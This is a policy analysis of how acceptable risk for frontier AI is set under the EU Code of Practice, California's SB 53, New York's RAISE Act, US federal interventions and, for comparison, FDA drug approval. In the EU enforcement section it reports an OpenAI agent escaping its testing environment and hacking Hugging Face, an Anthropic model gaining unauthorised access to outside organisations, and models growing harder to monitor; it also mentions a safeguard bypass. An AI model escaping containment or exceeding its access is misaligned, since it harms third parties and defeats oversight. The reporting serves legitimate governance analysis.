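The Commission appointed independent experts to lead drafting. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald as the chairs of the safety chapter, who worked with six vice-chairs. Bengio and Samwald are AI researchers, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. The experts took nine months and published several drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments through channels including a survey and workshops for providers. By the Commission's count, more than 1,000 companies,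 academics, civil society groups and others contributed to the Code as a whole.

That is a far wider consultation than any developer has held on its own framework. But the participants only gave advice, and the chairs decided what to write. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They approved a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but not a level of acceptable risk, because the Code does not contain one. Parliament did not vote on the Code.

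The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about who makes the rules, because Article 55 does not contain the word "acceptable" and the legislature never debated the Code's procedure for applying it.

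A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company has to show how its own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code therefore influences even the companies that rejected it. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

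### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced in English by the Future of Life Institute, governs the criteria for acceptable risk. The company starts from the systemic risks it has identified, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

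For each risk, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, but they may also take into account the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For risks other than the compulsory four, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

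The company writes its own tiers, which are capability thresholds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued that, for tiers that could rank systems by expected harm, defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Under the Code, a company defines its tiers by capability and may choose to add estimates of harm, so it can define them all without deciding how many deaths it would accept.

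The company must then describe how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the model's "overall systemic risk". A developer that would accept 40 added deaths a year from biological attacks and another 40 from cyberattacks must therefore consider whether 80 is acceptable. This improves on frameworks that treat each danger separately, but it covers only one company's model at a time, not the combined risk from all developers.

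The company also has to justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. In principle this is the most demanding part of the measure, because the company must give a reason as well as a rule. But the measure does not define "acceptable", so the company has to supply both the argument and the standard for judging it. The company might compare its risks with those that nuclear regulators allow or point to the quality of its safeguards, and the measure does not rank one kind of reason above the other.

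When the company applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The Code does not set the size of the margin, but it must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests failed to bring out everything it can do, and that people get around the safeguards.

The size of the margin can decide whether a company releases a model. In the invented example, safeguards cut the deaths a model adds each year from 100 to 10, well within the tolerance of 50. Suppose that the tests missed half of the danger, so the true figure without safeguards is 200, and that attackers learn enough tricks that the safeguards stop only 70% of the harm. The model then adds 60 deaths a year, which exceeds the tolerance. A company that allowed for both errors would withhold the model. A company that allowed only for the weak tests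 would estimate 20 deaths and release it, and both could describe their margins as appropriate.

Measure 3.4 requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of each risk. The estimate may be a number, a word such as "moderate", or a combination such as an unlikely event with a high impact. The company does not have to express its estimate and its tiers in the same terms, so it can judge a catastrophe "unlikely" but decide on release by looking at test scores, without ever stating how unlikely a catastrophe must be.

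Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must address them before continuing. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. On paper, this is stricter than several company frameworks because it applies during development and covers foreseeable problems. But the company itself makes the determination that triggers these requirements.

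Measure 4.1 has no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025 and has since reserved the right, in its own policy, to continue when competitors would impose much of the risk anyway. Whether that policy is compatible with the measure depends on whether a signatory may count only marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what others would impose, when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The measure does not specify this. Another part of the Code does use a marginal argument, because it does not require a company to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. One developer's decision to publish its model can therefore reduce what the Code requires of others.

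### Who takes part in the decision

A signatory's framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead. A company can meet this requirement by stating that outsiders have no influence. The Code mentions lay interviews, surveys and community consultations, but only as optional ways to learn about a model's effects. xAI's framework lists the same methods in much the same words, so its mention of "community consultations" is probably better evidence that xAI followed the Code than that the company meant to ask anyone how much risk to accept.

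The Code is much more specific about responsibilities inside the company. It presumes that a signatory has allocated them properly if a board committee oversees systemic risk, the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing it, and auditors check the process. Another executive, who must not be responsible for research or products, monitors how the company manages the risk.

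In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these rules with a detailed checklist. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, the area it finds most in need of clarification. Following the checklist could make a company's decisions more careful, but it would not change who makes them.

### What the AI Office sees and what it can do

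The AI Office sees much more than the public does. A company must finalize its first framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and send the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The Office may have only about a week to review the criteria before release. By the release date, the company must also give the Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and names the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately submits an interim version that includes the justification. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model. The public gets only summaries of these documents, and only as far as publishing them is necessary to assess or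 reduce systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through the Office, has been able to demand documents, access models for its own evaluations and require a company to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these "among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed" over frontier AI. The Office calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice". A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

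The Commission's power to withdraw a model comes closest to a public decision about acceptable risk. If it withdrew a model whose developer had judged the risk acceptable, it would replace the company's judgement with its own, under authority from Parliament and the Council. But it would be rejecting a level of risk rather than approving one, for a single model, after people had already been exposed. Other developers would learn that this risk was too high, but not necessarily where the limit was.

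### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the requests covered security, safety and copyright. More than 30 providers received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

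Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said model recalls were possible in extreme cases.

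Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the Office asked both companies about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

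Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The companies can point to the Act's exclusion of research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while the Commission can point to Article 55, which expressly includes risks that stem from the "development" of these models. Some of the gravest dangers, such as a model that evades its developer's control, could arise before release, and if the Act does not apply at that stage, only the developer's own risk tolerance does.

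### Enforcing definitions that the companies wrote

The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Much of the Code requires signatories to follow criteria they set themselves. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office is enforcing the law against "definitions it has little power over" and cannot easily compare.

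Her examples come from the documents that developers publish. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, since it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, but it depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse. OpenAI does not distinguish that judgment from a technical one in its system card. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. In doing so, the company decided to accept a risk, and more testing could not have settled whether it should.

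Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements and require each company to declare its choice at every point, so that outsiders could compare companies and object. She does not want the Office to make the choices itself, because she thinks fixed safety standards are unrealistic while the technology moves so fast. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, describes a similar problem in biological risk, where methods, baselines and formats differ so much that regulators struggle to compare results. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. Three civil society groups went further in an open letter that Uuk describes. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about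 themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

The Office is less constrained than the criticism suggests. A signatory's tiers and safety margin must be "appropriate", and the signatories have agreed to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. So the Office can tell a company that a tier is too lax or a justification too weak. A company that changes its criteria must also explain the change and send the new version to the Office within five business days, so it can't quietly lower its standards after a bad test result. The weakness is that the Office has not published an acceptable level of risk of its own, so it has no consistent basis for telling one company that its risk is too high and another that its risk is acceptable.

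The AI Office also needs enough staff to examine the companies' arguments. The chairs and vice-chairs endorsed a proposal for 100 staff in its safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

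The Office must review the Code at least every two years, so it could propose a numerical limit, or a method for setting one, in 2027. Signatories would then decide whether to sign the new text. A company that found the limit too strict could refuse to sign and defend its own approach under Article 55, which only Parliament and the Council can change.

### Standards that leave the level blank

Providers may rely on the Code only until a European standard replaces it, so technical standards committees may eventually take over its role. Existing general standards on AI risk do not set an acceptable level of risk either.

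The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, asks organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance, but states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST recognises that laws, industry norms and communities can influence the level, and advises organisations to define a reasonable one where no guidance exists. It recommends that development and deployment stop when catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. The organisation also decides how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as present.

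ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard from the same year, applies the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI. Under ISO 31000, an organisation specifies how much risk it may take in relation to its objectives. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use to write safety standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including possible gains, while Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Falling behind a competitor is a risk to a developer under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 faithfully and still set a risk tolerance very different from one that protects the public. Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on society's current values but does not specify who should determine what those values are.

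At the Commission's request, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting standards on risk management and related subjects for a different part of the AI Act. This part covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Article 55 does not use the word "acceptable", but Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgment, but in the first instance it is the provider. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

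### Value judgements in technical committees

Before the Act became law, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, which are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Companies can afford to send people to years of technical meetings, while consumer groups often can't, and Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards.

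In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that the Commission's draft requirement for providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable, because a provider can almost always do a little more at some cost. They preferred a reasonableness test that openly weighs costs and benefits, much as HSE's ALARP rule does. But they recognised that such a test depends on values, and that to be legitimate it would need detailed guidance or involvement by regulators, as well as meaningful input from the people affected.

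Defenders of the system reply that legislators have divided the work this way since the 1980s. Parliament and the Council set the essential requirements for products such as lifts and toys, and specialists who know what can be built and measured supply the details. The procedure is also more open than its critics imply. National standards bodies invite public comments on drafts, and EU law obliges the European bodies to encourage consumer groups and trade unions to take part. The Commission checks the result, and Parliament or any member state can formally object to it. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in giving people access to standards that form part of EU law.

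This is a good answer for questions like how to measure a system's error rate. It is less convincing for how many errors people should have to bear, which is not a technical question, just as a developer's risk tolerance is not. Consumer groups and unions can also only attend and comment, while the national standards bodies vote.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, doubted that the committees would make such choices. They examined the history of one major standards body and found that it had usually followed existing consensus. Where there is no consensus, a committee that works this way leaves the question for the developer or user to answer. The Code of Practice was drafted through a different process, but it also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the companies and does not specify how many deaths are tolerable.

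Laux and colleagues want standards to require companies to test, document and publish enough for people with the legitimacy to decide to judge locally what risk is acceptable. A hospital, for example, could use this information to decide whether a diagnostic system's error rate suits its patients, and decline to buy the system if it doesn't. This approach works less well for frontier models, because no local body can opt out of the risk that someone elsewhere will use a model to start an epidemic.

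## State law and federal intervention in the United States

Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier models, so states and the president's administration have acted without one. California and New York require developers to publish their own thresholds. Federal officials have gone further by holding back particular models, but they have not published the standard they used.

### California's SB 53

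California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A gang that used a model to find software flaws but directed the attack itself would probably fall outside this definition.

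SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine which harms the law covers, but don't limit how likely those harms may be. The law's only words about likelihood are "foreseeable and material", which it doesn't define. A developer that considers the invented model's 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a major attack material must manage that risk under its published framework, but may still accept it. The definition would exclude a model that killed ten people in one attack every year, because no single incident is large enough, even though the expected toll is the same as the invented model's.

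A California State Assembly committee analysed a version of the bill that set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and would have required outside audits from 2030. By the time of a later Assembly analysis, legislators had lowered the threshold to 50. They also dropped the audit requirement. The lower threshold brings more incidents under the law, but it doesn't make the law stricter about how likely each one can be.

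SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers because a rival's model gives the same ones. The baseline resembles the fixed ones that OpenAI and Google use to define their capability levels, although it still moves as people publish more elsewhere.

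The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These duties do not require the company to state a risk tolerance.

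The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if one of these companies fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Companies therefore have a legal duty to follow their frameworks, which they did not have under the Seoul commitments. This also gives them a reason to promise less, because the state can penalise a company for continuing past a low threshold at which it promised to halt, but not for releasing the same model under a higher threshold. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company covered.

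The legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency" and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. It did not claim to have settled how much risk is acceptable. It drew on a report commissioned by the governor and on testimony at its own hearings, but it consulted people about a duty to disclose rather than a level of risk. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the bill changed significantly at the behest of AI developers. SB 53 also overrides any rule that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city could not impose a stricter limit than the developers' own.

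### How California can check what companies tell it

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. It lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and has public bodies verify what the companies report.

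A year after the law passed, the parts that rely on trusting companies were further along than the parts meant to verify what they do. Singer and colleagues consider several basic choices still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Meanwhile, models have been documented exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed.

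The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and, usually every three months, a summary of each large developer's assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 does not give the Office the power to test a model or demand the full assessment, so the Office depends heavily on what a company chooses to include in the summary. From January 2027, the Office must publish a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. From the same date, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the definition of a frontier model is out of date, but it does not have to do the same for the figure of 50 people.

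People who know enough about this subject to advise a state often end up working for the companies or the regulator. Two of the Carnegie report's writers and one of its advisers later made such moves: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, the other writer went to the Office of Emergency Services, and the adviser joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves. They show how few independent experts a state can call on, but they don't discredit the report's analysis, which recommends more verification than companies now face.

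### The ban that New York removed

In their original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York's legislators went beyond requiring disclosure and prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the final law drops both that prohibition and a yearly audit by an outside firm.

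Route Fifty reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened the negotiations with a text copied almost word for word from SB 53. Legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that the ban and a duty to write detailed safety standards that reasonably reduced the risk of harm had been removed by 11 December 2025. Hochul signed the Act eight days later. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

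Under the original Act, the state could have argued in court that a company had misjudged its own risk, and the court, not the company, would have made the final decision. "Unreasonable" is no more precise than "acceptable", and the ban specified no probability either, but courts are used to this kind of question. In negligence cases, they often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Over time, developers might have learned from court decisions roughly where the limit was.

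The ban was open to reasonable objections. A developer could not have known in advance what a judge would consider unreasonable, and the first clear ruling might have come only after a disaster. A court would also have struggled to estimate the chance of an event that had never happened. These objections apply to a vague standard, and the legislature could have met them by giving a regulator the power to define it, but the standard was removed instead.

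The final Act creates a regulator of sorts. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Hochul signed the finished version on 27 March 2026, that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. The office could probably require companies to explain their thresholds in more detail. Justifying a limit on risk would be harder, because the legislature removed one kind of limit from the bill.

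Both laws may also be temporary. A week before Hochul signed New York's law, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### A federal threshold set in secret

The federal government became more involved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

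Developers of covered models could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, which the government would help to choose. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

The order's capability threshold covers only cyberattacks. It resembles the thresholds that companies write, except that a public official sets it and the public can't read it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined, and suggests that Congress consider whether some models need mandatory testing. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. Keeping the threshold secret has some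 justification, since a published test of hacking ability could show attackers which models to seek out. Secrecy is harder to justify for the amount of risk that officials would tolerate once a model passed the threshold, and the order does not ask anyone to determine that amount.

An analysis of the order in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences anyway, because it would have needed a new law or an existing power to do so. The order cited no existing power, but the administration found one ten days later.

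### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the government directed the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

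Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Officials had only verbally described a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over such narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

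That is an argument from marginal risk, and Anthropic later gave its evidence for it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who used the bypass to find several vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. These results are good evidence that the known bypass was minor, but weaker evidence that nobody would soon find a worse one, which may have been the government's concern.

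The administration never published the directive, so we can only infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to certain customers in China. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world from a product that had previously faced no export restrictions.

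An export control is an odd way to decide how much risk the public should bear. The directive's terms left every American free to use both models, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Congress had given the department authority over who abroad may obtain a dangerous technology, but had not asked it to decide what chance of a cyberattack is acceptable for people in the United States.

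On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick what standard the department had applied. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains 12 questions, including whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, whether models still on the market had the same capability, whether the developer had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide on restoring access. The members understood the directive to rest on a rule about military-intelligence uses abroad and asked for the facts behind it. They also asked whether the department had bypassed a public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

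Lutnick partly reversed the decision on 26 June. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes his letter: "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". He reserved the right to change the restrictions again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the usual export-control concern that a product will reach the wrong hands. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Lutnick described the two weeks as work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

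The public record therefore contains at least three possible criteria: whether anyone could bypass the safeguards, whether the model might reach hostile users, and whether it suited American interests. It does not specify an acceptable level of risk for any of them.

The intervention led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers were right about the old ones, the government had withdrawn a well-protected model. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its future models and their safeguards. It acknowledged that governments still had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google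 on a scale for the severity of bypasses, so any common standard that emerges from this episode will start from the companies' draft.

### A request that OpenAI accepted

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 only on a limited scale. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

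OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it launched the model for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of around 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

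No law required any of this, and OpenAI had no order to appeal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) treats the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, and its central question is whether the company had a real choice. Adam Conner had set out the case in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step does. The order disclaimed any licence, and ten days later the government withdrew a company's models. The next company accepted a request to hold back, officials then told it when it could proceed, and every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses such a request.

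The last point is a plausible inference about motive, but OpenAI has not said that it felt threatened. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted a request to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, so the one company known to have refused was also the one that received an order. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nobody outside the government can tell how much the dispute with the Pentagon affected the June decision, and a published criterion would have made that much easier to judge.

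Conner, a critic of the administration, concedes that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Governments sometimes have to act before there is time for a hearing, and the administration acted three days after a release. Unlike developers, it also answers to voters. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

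### The framework nobody can read

The administration said it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it did not publish the framework, name the companies taking part or explain its legal authority. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to obtain this information under the Freedom of Information Act. In mid-October, Conner's list of open questions included which models the framework covers and who may see it. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's report *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

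| Decision | Who made it | Published criterion | How someone could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds under SB 53 | Each developer | The developer's own framework | The Attorney General can enforce the framework but can't replace its thresholds |
| Which models are "covered" | Director of the NSA | None | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | None | In court on narrow grounds, or by negotiating |
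| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | None | There was no order to contest |

A company has few grounds to contest the withdrawal in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. It can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate and had its models back in less than three weeks, probably sooner than a court would have ruled. People who thought the government had let the models return too early had even less recourse, since they were not part of the negotiations and had no criterion to hold the department to.

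The June decisions come closer to ratification, as defined here, than anything a developer has done, because officials with public authority made them. But the officials approved or refused particular products without stating the level of risk they were approving. An AI developer therefore has to ask officials whether its next model will pass, whereas a nuclear operator could read the NRC's safety goals and dispute them.

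## Medicines: regulators weigh benefit against harm

Medicines regulators also approve or refuse one product at a time. US law sets no limit on how many deaths a drug may cause. A cancer drug that kills 1 patient in 100 may be acceptable, while a headache pill that kills 1 in 100,000 may not be. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a legal test through a largely public procedure, and patients can still decline a drug it approves.

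### From "safe" to a balance

Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without approval. Any person may apply for approval under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, with full reports of investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. Congress gave the decision to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates it to the FDA.

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) interprets "safe", for drugs, to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks, because any drug can harm someone and a literal reading would rule out all of them. In 2012, Congress ordered the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but specified that the framework would not change the criteria for approval.

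The company that wants to sell the drug, called the sponsor, designs and pays for the trials. FDA reviewers then assess the results under four headings: the disease, the treatments patients already have, the drug's benefit, and its risks and how to manage them. Under each heading they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. The framework is qualitative and has no formula for combining the four parts.

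The FDA tolerates less risk when safer treatments exist or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent a disease. It accepts more risk and more uncertainty when a disease is serious and patients have few options. It also considers some harms to people other than the patient, such as those who misuse opioid painkillers prescribed to someone else.

The FDA considers patients' wishes but is not bound by them. It would refuse a drug it expected to do more harm than good overall, even if some patients wanted it, unless it could identify the people likely to benefit. This restricts the choices of informed adults, but patients can't run the trials they would need to understand what they were choosing.

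The FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts on difficult decisions. A 1972 law formalised these committees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*. They usually meet in public, and anyone may speak or write to them. The committees vote, but the FDA does not have to follow their votes. For the natalizumab meeting described below, the FDA's *CDER 2006 Meeting Documents* lists conflict-of-interest statements, briefing papers, the questions put to the committee, minutes and transcripts.

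By law, the FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing, unless the two agree on a longer period. A refusal is easier to contest in court than an approval. An applicant that is refused can appeal to a federal court, but other people often can't sue, though they can petition the agency. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone could not challenge the FDA's looser rules for it, because those rules had not injured them.

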